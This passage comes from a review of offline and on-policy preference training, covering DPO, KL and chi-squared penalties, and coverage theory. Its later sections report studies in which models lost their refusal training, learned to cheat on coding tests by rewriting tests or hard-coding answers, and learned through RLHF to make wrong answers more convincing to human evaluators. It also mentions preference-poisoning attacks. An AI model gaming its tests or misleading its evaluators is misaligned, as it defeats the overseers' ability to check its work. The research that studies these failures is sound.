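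| Recordings | Average of recordings | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one middling policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, several policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, middling and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, the agent trained on the negated reward scored more than twice as high as the recorded behaviour. It also stayed upright for an average of 998 out of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings.

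The explanation combines pessimism with the way the data was recorded. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, and Li and colleagues removed the falls themselves from the datasets with wrong rewards. Falling therefore leads to states the data does not cover, and a pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about such states. If each step upright earns a reward of −1 and future rewards are discounted by 1% per step, staying upright forever has a value of −100. The settings for ATAC allowed values as low as twice the worst possible total, here −200, so an agent that expects −200 after a fall should stay upright even though every step is penalised. In the recordings, the runs that stayed upright longest also tended to score highest.

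Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total recorded reward}]\quad\text{subject to never leaving the data}$$

The data has a "positive bias" if every good solution to this problem also does well under the true reward. Even a wrong reward then leads to good behaviour. The algorithms are called doubly robust because either a correct reward or positively biased data is enough, as long as the data covers an optimal policy. On-policy reinforcement learning lacks the second protection because nothing keeps it within the data.

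The bias is weaker in other rows of the table. Several policies produced the second set of recordings, so an agent could stay within the data in more ways, including poor ones. Half-cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so survival is not a sign of quality, and wrong rewards produced agents worse than the average recording. More varied data thus made a correct reward more important, although variety is usually considered an advantage in coverage theory.

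The algorithm mattered too. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, scored 81.4 when trained on the true reward with recordings of a moderately skilled two-legged walker, but only 2.0 when trained with a reward of zero. Li and colleagues also chose each algorithm's degree of pessimism by checking the true score, separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, which a developer who has only the flawed reward could not do.

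They tested safety more directly by deleting every unsafe step from 16 datasets and training on the rest with the correct task reward. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task did so on seven, although it had access to all the data and the costs. On the four tasks that involved moving in circles, ATAC's costs were roughly three to six times the limit. Deleting unsafe examples is therefore a serious option, but it didn't reliably make the agents safe.

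#### What preference data lacks

Preference tuning may not meet the conditions behind these results. A preference dataset contains both preferred and rejected answers, so a policy can stay within the data and still give harmful answers. If the preferences were reversed, a pessimistic method's objective would favor the rejected answers. A developer could remove pairs in which both answers are unsafe, but the remaining pairs would usually still include a worse answer.

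The long-term part of the mechanism is also mostly missing from preference training. A robot that makes one mistake may soon be in a state that nobody recorded. Preference training usually treats a whole answer as one decision, and a bad answer does not cut the recording short. Agents that carry out many steps are closer to the robot case if their developers keep only the runs that a supervisor did not have to stop.

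Finally, ordinary DPO is not pessimistic. As the null-space argument showed, its loss does not prevent the policy from moving probability onto answers outside the data. The robot results therefore support pessimistic training on selectively recorded data, and DPO on a typical preference dataset involves neither.

### What a KL penalty adds

In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues compare DPO with standard RLHF when both learn from the same preference pairs. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while RLHF needs only coverage of policies near the reference.

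Their counterexample is stricter than the earlier null-space example, because it assumes that DPO's implicit reward is nearly correct on the data. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never gives $y_3$. Both covered answers have a true reward of 0 but an implicit reward of −0.1, so the implicit reward still ranks them correctly. At a KL weight of 1, the probability of each covered answer is multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$, which leaves 9.5% for $y_3$. At a weight of 0.1, the factor is $e^{-1}$ and $y_3$ gets 63%. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases because the reference policy never gives $y_3$. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the infinite divergence is an idealisation, but a small error on covered answers can still shift a lot of probability to uncovered ones.

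RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so giving $y_3$ would incur the penalty directly. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

This holds because the policy must do at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, and its average score can exceed the reference's by at most $2R$. Assuming bounded rewards is realistic because developers commonly clip or normalise reward scores, but DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound.

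The guarantee is weaker than it looks because a bounded KL divergence can allow an enormous increase in one answer's probability. With scores between −1 and 1 and a KL weight of 0.1, the bound is 20 nats. A policy could stay within it while always giving an answer that the reference policy gives only twice in a billion samples. Song and colleagues recognise this problem and conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty would not be safe under single-policy coverage alone. Their theorem is compatible with the earlier three-answer example, in which a frozen reward raised a harmful answer's probability from 1% to 21%.

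#### On-policy samples without labels

This analysis suggested a hybrid method, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to fixed preference pairs and uses fresh samples from the policy only to compute a KL penalty. HyPO does not score these samples, so training never reinforces an answer for getting a high score from a reward model.

In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 49 compared with 69 for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, DPO lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

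On-policy sampling can therefore provide some of its benefit without the search for high scores that worries advocates of fixed data. But HyPO did worse than published results for PPO on the summarisation task. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one, an advantage that coverage theory would not explain.

They also show that data can provide coverage without containing the answers themselves. If a model scores answers by a few features, the data needs enough variation in those features. DPO can then raise the probability of an excellent answer that nobody has compared while lowering that of every answer in the dataset. Global coverage is therefore less difficult than the figure of $10^{47}$ suggests. But if every accurate answer in the data is also long, adding more such comparisons won't separate accuracy from length.

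### A penalty that resists rare answers

A KL penalty limits the average logarithm of $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is too weak to act as pessimism. They combine it with a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the average of $z$ itself. The optimal policy then satisfies

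$$\beta\,(z+\log z)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For large rewards, $z$ grows roughly in proportion to the reward, whereas under a KL penalty alone it grows exponentially. Their method needs only a small change to DPO, which is to replace $\log z$ with $z+\log z$ in the loss.

The earlier example with a frozen reward shows the difference. Answer C is harmful and has a reference probability of 1%, but the reward model scores it at 4.

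| Penalty | KL weight $\beta$ | Probability of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 1.0% | 0.55 |
| KL | 1 | 21.3% | −0.43 |
| KL and chi-squared | 1 | 3.2% | 0.54 |
| KL | 0.1 | almost 100% | −5.00 |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.1 | 28% | −0.68 |

The combined penalty does much less damage at both weights, although it never improves on the untrained policy here. Part of its advantage comes from changing the policy less. When a KL penalty alone is strong enough to limit the change to 0.04 nats, the same as the combined penalty at a weight of 1, C gets 4.0% and the true reward is 0.47.

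Huang and colleagues prove that their method needs only single-policy coverage. The proof assumes that the answers in the dataset come from the reference policy, that the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters, and that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the combined penalty. The difference between the implied rewards of any two answers must also be bounded.

The last condition is important because, with only A and B in the data, even the new loss can reach its minimum at any probability for C. But if implied rewards can differ by at most 2 and the weight is 0.1, no answer can become more than 21 times as likely as under the reference policy. With DPO's logarithm, the same bound would allow a factor of almost 500 million. The new loss's tighter limit also keeps a good answer from becoming common if the reference policy almost never gives it. This agrees with the length experiments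 by Tajwar and colleagues, in which fixed data was adequate when the policy did not need to change much.

### Reweighting old pairs

A different remedy keeps the fixed pairs but changes how much each one counts. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) traces DPO's drift to a regulariser that acts on the wrong answers. To see why, expand the DPO loss for a small margin $m$:

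$$-\log\sigma(m)\approx\log 2-\frac{m}{2}+\frac{m^2}{8}$$

The squared term pulls the policy back towards the reference. If the pairs came from the current policy, its average pull would be in the same direction as a KL penalty's. With fixed pairs, the term acts on answers that the policy used to give but may now rarely give.

Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce than the reference policy was. In principle, this lets old data stand in for new samples, but the weights can become extreme. If a policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely, so one pair could dominate training. The method therefore caps the weights, which makes the correction incomplete.

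Weighting also cannot help with an answer that appears in no pair. It leaves the recorded preferences unchanged, so if the raters favoured flattery, pairs with flattering winners will count for more as the policy becomes more flattering.

### Fitting the policy to cautious rewards

A wider margin between the preferred and rejected answers always lowers DPO's loss, so DPO can also over-react to a single label. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a simplified language model that ignores word order, DPO moves probability from the preferred answer towards a string that repeats whichever word most distinguishes that answer from the rejected one. Training can therefore lead to an exploit like this string without drawing any samples from the model.

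Their alternative first trains a reward model on the pairs. It then trains the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two answers matches the difference between the model's scores:

$$\Big(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)-\big[s_\theta(x,y_1)-s_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

This is called distillation, because one model learns to reproduce another's scores. The scores are finite targets, and the developer can compute them all in advance. The policy still trains on a fixed set of answers.

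A single reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also use a set of plausible ones. Their pessimistic objective favours policies that improve on the reference even when scored by the least favourable model in the set. If only one model overrates an answer, the others limit the effect of that error. The set has to include at least one good approximation to the true reward, but if it includes too many different models, almost any change will score badly under one of them and the policy will barely move.

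They tested this on summarisation, using an "oracle" reward model as the true reward and relabelling the pairs with it. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. In the relabelled data overall, that share was 61%. For the ensemble, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length preferences.

When the longer summary won at most half the time, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won most of the time, distillation from one reward model did best. Adding pessimism directly to DPO gave no advantage over distillation. On a helpfulness dataset with no added bias, the gains were small. The ensemble beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time.

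### When a model cannot represent the right answer

Coverage theory usually assumes that the models are flexible enough to represent the true reward and the best policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and isolates its effect by giving every method unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. In the paper, online DPO collects true preferences on new answers.

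| What the models can represent | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| True reward and best policy | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| True reward only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| Best policy only | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Neither, with equivalent model classes | RLHF and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with different model classes | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

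The one-parameter length model from the earlier section illustrates the second row. Its 100-word, 200-word and padded 300-word answers have reference probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Suppose their true rewards are 0, 1 and −5, the KL weight is 1, and DPO has unlimited accurate comparisons of all three. Most comparisons are between the two shorter answers, so DPO learns to favour length. The padded answer's probability rises to 4.5%, and the penalised true reward falls from 0.39 to 0.34. RLHF with the correct reward learns a milder preference for length, giving the padded answer a probability of 2.5% and a penalised reward of 0.40. The policy class cannot favour 200 words without also favouring 300, and only RLHF fully accounts for the resulting loss of reward.

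The third row supports fixed data. A reward model that is too simple can discard information in the comparisons, and RLHF then optimises what remains. Developers have often used reward models much smaller than the policy. But when the two models are the same size, Shi and colleagues expect policy limitations to be more common, because a policy must predict how each token affects the eventual reward, while a reward model only scores finished answers.

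They also give a finite-data result that favours separate reward models. If the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, a reward model trained on $n$ samples can use this sparsity to achieve an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, these bounds show an advantage for the reward model only up to about a million samples.

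So even in theory, on-policy training is not always better, and it can be worse when the reward model is its weak part. But every comparison in the table treats the raters' preferences as the true reward, so none covers cases where the raters want the wrong thing.

### What coverage leaves out

Coverage cannot fully explain why on-policy training did better in the 2024 experiments. On most of Tang and colleagues' tasks, using the same pairs in shuffled order removed most of the advantage.

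The theorems do not contradict this, because they concern the policy that training would reach if it minimised the loss. A dataset can contain enough information to identify a good policy even if gradient descent does not find that policy. Song and colleagues state that their analysis is statistical and does not cover optimisation. A guarantee based on coverage is therefore incomplete for a real training run, which uses a particular loss, takes the data in a particular order and stops early.

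Coverage may matter more for safety than the shuffling experiment suggests, because rare harm can have little effect on average win rates. A coverage coefficient depends on the worst-covered answer, so it is more informative about rare exploits.

### Biases that the data supports

Pessimism protects against errors caused by too little data. It offers no lasting protection when raters systematically prefer the wrong answer, because their comparisons make that preference look well supported.

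Suppose a padded answer is worse than a concise one, but raters prefer it 73% of the time. A cautious method favours an answer only if its win rate, minus two standard errors, is above 50%. With 9 comparisons at that rate, the lower estimate is about 43%, so the method leaves the policy unchanged. With 25 comparisons the estimate is 55%, and with 2,500 it is 71%, so collecting more data leads the method to favour the worse answer.

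The same limit appears in the guarantee. Suppose the reward implied by the labels differs from the true reward by up to $b$ on any answer. The pessimistic policy's loss against a good policy $\pi^*$ is then at most

$$2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon}+2b$$

More data can shrink the first term towards zero, but it leaves the second unchanged. Chi-squared penalties and importance weights do not remove the second term, although a stronger penalty can limit how much the bias affects the policy. Stopping early or staying close to the reference policy has the same effect, but also prevents some real improvements.

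A policy's tendency to stay within its data can even make a bias harder to correct. Li and colleagues warn that an offline algorithm can absorb social biases from its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not easily remove them. If the data contains only biased behaviour, a strongly pessimistic policy will stick to that behaviour. The same selectiveness that protected the hopping robot from a wrong reward can therefore stop a correct reward from changing what a policy does.

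The ensemble experiment by Fisch and colleagues shows that a remedy requires reward models that differ in the relevant bias. When short summaries were overrepresented among the preferred responses, the trained policy often matched a reward model with the opposite length preference. This was possible because the researchers knew that length was the problem and deliberately gave the models different length preferences. An ensemble of successive versions of one reward model brought no gain. Choosing the most pessimistic model cannot remove an error that every model shares, such as scoring flattery two points too high.

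A developer who does not yet know the bias needs information from outside the original comparisons. Some later methods train conservatively on fixed data and then move to online reinforcement learning, which lets people examine the policy's own answers.

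## 2024 to 2026: unsafe behaviour learned from fixed data

The experiments described so far mostly measured the average quality of a model's answers. From 2024, researchers also tested whether training on fixed data can make a model behave harmfully. In several studies it did, even when a reader would have found little wrong with the preferred answers in the data.

### Refusal training that backfired

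*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train the chat models Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety test. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. When both answers had the same label, a reward model usually decided which was preferred.

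After one pass through this data, both models refused less often. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out requests. The data was meant to teach only refusal, so there was no helpfulness goal to trade off against safety. Before training, Llama twice refused to write an email encouraging retired women to join a pyramid scheme, but afterwards it wrote one.

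The problem seems to have arisen because the models were already so safe. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal over another. This often lowers the probabilities of both answers, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. Displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, but in these runs much of it went to answers that complied with the request.

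#### Where the probability goes

The null-space argument showed that the DPO loss does not determine which other answers gain. Razin and colleagues found that the model's internal geometry has a lot to do with it. A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$ and gives each possible next token $z$ a logit $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, where $W_z$ is a vector belonging to that token. Suppose the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ are one token each. If the token vectors stay fixed, a training step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$ and changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to

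$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

When the two answers are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share. The remainder may have little to do with why the preferred answer was acceptable.

In a simple example, a model's token vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "Yes" is $(1,0)$, "No" is $(-1,0)$ and "Never" is $(-1.5,1)$. Each step of training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state $h$ by $(0.5,-1)$, which lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. "Yes" gains because "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves $h$ towards agreement. If the model starts at 85% "No", 10% "Yes" and 5% "Never", four such steps take it to 13% "No" and 87% "Yes". Over the same steps, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47 at a KL weight of 0.1.

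Razin and colleagues saw the same reversal in a real model. They trained OLMo 1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", and after five steps the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average. But by step 25, most of the probability had gone to a variant of "no" with a leading space. Which response gains probability can therefore depend on when training stops.

#### A filter for similar pairs

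For longer answers they derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w, H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors along the preferred and the rejected answer. A high score means the model represents the two answers as similar. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training. In tests on groups of pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of general preference pairs, the higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, as predicted. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the size of the drop.

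Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rates. Most of these pairs set a refusal against a compliant answer, which fits the earlier SafeRLHF experiment, where removing pairs whose two answers were of the same kind made DPO safer. The preferred answers still lost probability, though less than without the filter, so the filter probably also changed where the probability went.

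The filter discards most of the data. Keeping 5% of the training set leaves about 18 pairs, and refusal rates began to fall again once the researchers kept more than 15%. Training on pairs of human-labelled refusals and compliant answers written by other models also avoided the problem without filtering, but the researchers used a learning rate one-fifth as high for those pairs, which may have helped.

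### Preferred answers from a stronger model

Developers often build preference pairs by taking the preferred answers from a strong model and the rejected ones from the model they want to train. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared this with other ways of making pairs. They fine-tuned six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then ran DPO on pairs built from 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts. They then tested each model on harmful requests from AdvBench, a jailbreaking test. GPT-4o rated 100 answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

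| Attack success rate after DPO | GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | Best and worst from 11 models | Original human-labelled pairs | Best and worst of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 66% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
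| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 39% | 41% | 29% |

Larger open models did no better than GPT-4o as the source of preferred answers, with attack success rates of 33 to 69%. Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that data from several models improves performance on general tasks, but their tables show almost no difference. When they trained on general prompts instead, using GPT-4o's answers rather than the model's own changed the average over five benchmarks by at most one percentage point. A developer looking only at those benchmarks would have had no reason to avoid GPT-4o's answers.

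The GPT-4o pairs differ from the pairs of the model's own answers in both who wrote the answers and how the winner was chosen. A reward model chose the winners among the model's own answers, whereas GPT-4o's answer was assumed to be the better one in the GPT-4o pairs. A reward model also chose the winners in the pool of answers from 11 models, so comparing that pool with the model's own answers is a fairer test of the effect of authorship. Averaged over the six models, the attack success rate was 14% for the model's own answers, 22% for the pool and 54% for the GPT-4o pairs.

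The advantage of the model's own answers over the pool is also uncertain, because with only 100 test answers, a gap of a few points could be chance. On a cruder measure based on refusal phrases in the answer, the pool did at least as well on all six models.

Another arm of the study suggests that much of the harm comes from pairing answers from different sources. Wang and colleagues kept the human-preferred answers from the original dataset and replaced only the rejected ones with the target model's own. The average attack success rate rose from 26% to 57%.

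#### Telling the two classes apart

When one author writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, a model can lower its loss by learning to recognise the author. Wang and colleagues tested how easy this is by training a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it gave nearly all preferred answers a score close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones a score close to 0. On the model's own pairs, the scores overlapped. DPO's training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs but declined slowly on the model's own pairs.

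The DPO gradient suggests why that is a problem. A pair's influence on the policy is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin between its two implicit rewards. At the start of training, $m$ is 0 and the factor is 0.5. If a difference in style alone widens the margin to 5, the factor drops to 0.007, and the policy learns almost nothing more about safety from that pair.

Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they could not find the cue that the models were using. They tried cleaning the pairs that set human-preferred answers against the model's own, which had given an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average length of the two kinds of answer, to remove the shortcut that DPO had exploited on summaries, brought the rate to 49%. Keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt brought it to 53%, and removing stray formatting brought it to 60%.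 Perhaps some combination of subtler differences revealed who had written each answer.

Attack success rates were lowest for models trained on moderately separable pairs. Pairs that were very hard to separate produced less safe models, presumably because two nearly identical answers carry little information about safety. Razin and colleagues' pairs of refusals would be an extreme case.

### Who wrote the answers, and when

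The safest models in Wang and colleagues' study learned from their own answers, but these were a fixed dataset. The model wrote them before DPO began, a reward model labelled them once, and training drew no further samples. The result therefore doesn't show that on-policy training is safer. Developers can choose who writes the answers separately from whether new ones are collected during training. They can freeze a set of the model's own answers, as both of these studies did, or add a stronger model's answers to each new batch during on-policy training.

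Fixed data can also be unsafe when the model wrote the answers itself. In Razin and colleagues' study, training models on pairs of their own answers undid their refusals. Wang and colleagues may have got a different result because the two answers in each of their pairs differed more. They took the best and worst of several answers from models with less safety training, while Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from models that usually refused. Neither study tested this explanation.

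Sampling new answers during training could still have helped in the refusal experiment. As Llama began to comply with unsafe requests, fresh samples would have contained more compliant answers to pair with refusals, and the CHES filter kept pairs like these. This is only a prediction, because Razin and colleagues had no arm with fresh labels. They also point out that iterative DPO on a fairly safe model starts from the same kind of data as their experiment.

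### Exploits handed on through fine-tuning

Preference training usually starts from a model already trained to imitate recorded answers, so exploits in those answers can affect both fixed-data and on-policy training. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) studied the extreme case of a dataset made up mostly of deliberate exploits. The tasks were harmless, but models trained on them also misbehaved in other ways.

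*Countdown-Code* (2026), by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, studies small numbers of exploits that enter the data by accident. Its task gives a model some numbers and asks for an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file that defines the problem and the file that tests the solution, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or making the test accept anything. The proxy reward is whether the test passes. A program that keeps a copy of the original problem can compute the true reward exactly.

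Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were exploits, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. The filter could not remove them, since an exploit passes the test by definition. They then fine-tuned several models on this data and ran reinforcement learning with the test result as the main reward.

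Without the fine-tuning stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, which had not cheated before, reached peak cheating rates of 80 to 90%. But Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed close to zero throughout, and some smaller models cheated only occasionally unless the researchers raised the share of exploits. Models fine-tuned on sets of 2,000 solutions began to cheat earlier when 10 or 20% of the solutions were exploits than when 5% were.

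The recorded exploits may also have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5 7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target instead. The cheating also extended beyond the arithmetic game. On HumanEval, a standard coding test, the share of passing solutions that a monitor judged to be exploits rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5 7B. These solutions hard-coded answers to the visible tests, a different exploit from the one in the training data.

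Both stages contributed to the cheating. Models almost never cheated straight after fine-tuning, and most models given reinforcement learning without fine-tuning did not learn to cheat. Production runs have shown that on-policy training can also reinforce exploits that a model discovers by itself, but here the fixed data made the exploits much easier to discover.

#### Honest answers that still taught cheating

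Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, removed the exploits from their data and still produced a model that cheated more. They gave GPT-4o mini coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, so a solution could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case. With a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if it had to do this, the model cheated 28% of the time.

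The researchers used a language-model judge and their own inspection to keep only honest solutions, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the system prompt from these examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on them. On new problems from the same source, the model cheated more than it had before training. When they kept the prompt during fine-tuning, cheating went down.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the solutions. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the reasoning raised the option of working around the incorrect expectations, but the code that followed was correct. With the prompt removed, the fine-tuned model learned to reason about the tests without being instructed to, and its code apparently followed that reasoning more often than the code in its training examples had.

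Training on the same 146 examples made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated a great deal, cheat less. Every model cheated more when the prompt was deleted than when it was kept. Azarbal and colleagues could have tested their explanation directly by training on the solutions without the reasoning, but they did not. They think this effect is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack their rewards. Their experiment does show that, in at least one kind of coding task, correct labels on final answers can be insufficient to prevent cheating.

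### What an audit would catch

Defenders of fixed data can reply that these are all faults in the data, which a developer can find and remove before training. The best evidence for this comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who deleted every exploit from the o4-mini solutions, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the rest, and ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems without exploits, more than with any other remedy they tried. Penalising exploits during reinforcement learning also worked, but it needs a detector that runs throughout training.

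Another advantage of auditing a fixed dataset is that false alarms do little harm. Suppose a checker catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions. Applied to the o4-mini data, it would discard about 770 honest solutions, which the developer can easily spare, and leave about 19 exploits. The policy also never trains against the checker, so it doesn't learn to evade it. It is unknown whether 19 exploits would be few enough, because Khalifa and colleagues tested complete removal but no other contamination rate below 1.2%.

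An audit that misses most exploits may achieve very little. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests this with a set of recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contain exploits, and only a fifth of those are labelled. Deleting every labelled session would still leave exploits in 44% of the remaining sessions. Fine-tuning Qwen3 32B on this mixture increased its rate of reward hacking.

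The checker also needs information that the proxy reward does not measure. Khalifa and colleagues had the original arithmetic problems, so they could verify every solution exactly. Nobody can check as exactly whether an answer flatters its reader, and auditors who share the original raters' tastes will approve the same answers. An auditor looking for dangerous content might approve the exploits in *School of Reward Hacks* because the tasks were harmless.

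Reading the pairs one at a time would not have prevented the failure in the refusal experiment, because in most pairs both answers were sensible refusals and an auditor would have had no reason to object to either. The CHES score flags such pairs, but it depends on the hidden vectors of the model being trained, so a dataset that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. Dropping pairs whose answers are both refusals or both compliant is a simpler rule that might prevent most of the problem.

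The GPT-4o pairs would also look fine to a reader, perhaps even good, since a stronger model wrote the preferred answers. A linear classifier run over the whole dataset would reveal the problem, as would a training loss that collapses within a few steps. Repairing the data is harder, since none of the three clean-ups Wang and colleagues tried clearly helped, and it may be more practical to collect different pairs.

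Azarbal and colleagues' data had already passed an audit of its final answers. An auditor who read the reasoning would have caught some suspicious examples, but seven of the ten that one of the researchers sampled at random looked innocent. The deleted system prompt was a clearer warning sign. Developers who keep a record of the prompts used to generate their data could at least find the examples that a model wrote under instructions to cheat.

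An attacker can also tamper with fixed data before training starts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses how flipping preference labels could steer DPO towards a policy the attacker chooses.

Given these gaps, a developer would want to test the trained model as well as its data. Sampling answers to unsafe requests would have immediately shown the fall in Llama's refusal rate. But it would have missed the problem in Khalifa and colleagues' models, which almost never cheated after fine-tuning and started only when reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

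## 2024 to 2026: exploits found through on-policy training

Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, but they had already seen how to do it in recorded solutions. In other cases, models found exploits during on-policy training that nobody had demonstrated, much as the Atari agents did against frozen rewards. These cases are the best evidence that training on a policy's own answers can be dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that fixed data would have been safer, because nobody trained a comparison model on fixed data.

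### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote programs for APPS problems. Both tasks have correct answers, so the researchers could check people's verdicts against them.

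They used PPO to train the models against three frozen rewards. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest of its tests. The researchers chose this rule after a pilot study in which people checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own.

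Thirty-five paid readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Frozen reward | Evaluators' error rate, before | After | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

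Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the readers' judgments were less accurate than chance. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there comes from how it presented its mistakes.

Carelessness does not explain the result either, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the programming result comes from ten people and is only just statistically significant.

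The question-answering model already invented evidence before PPO, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After PPO, the evidence it invented was more plausible and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The coding model's wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

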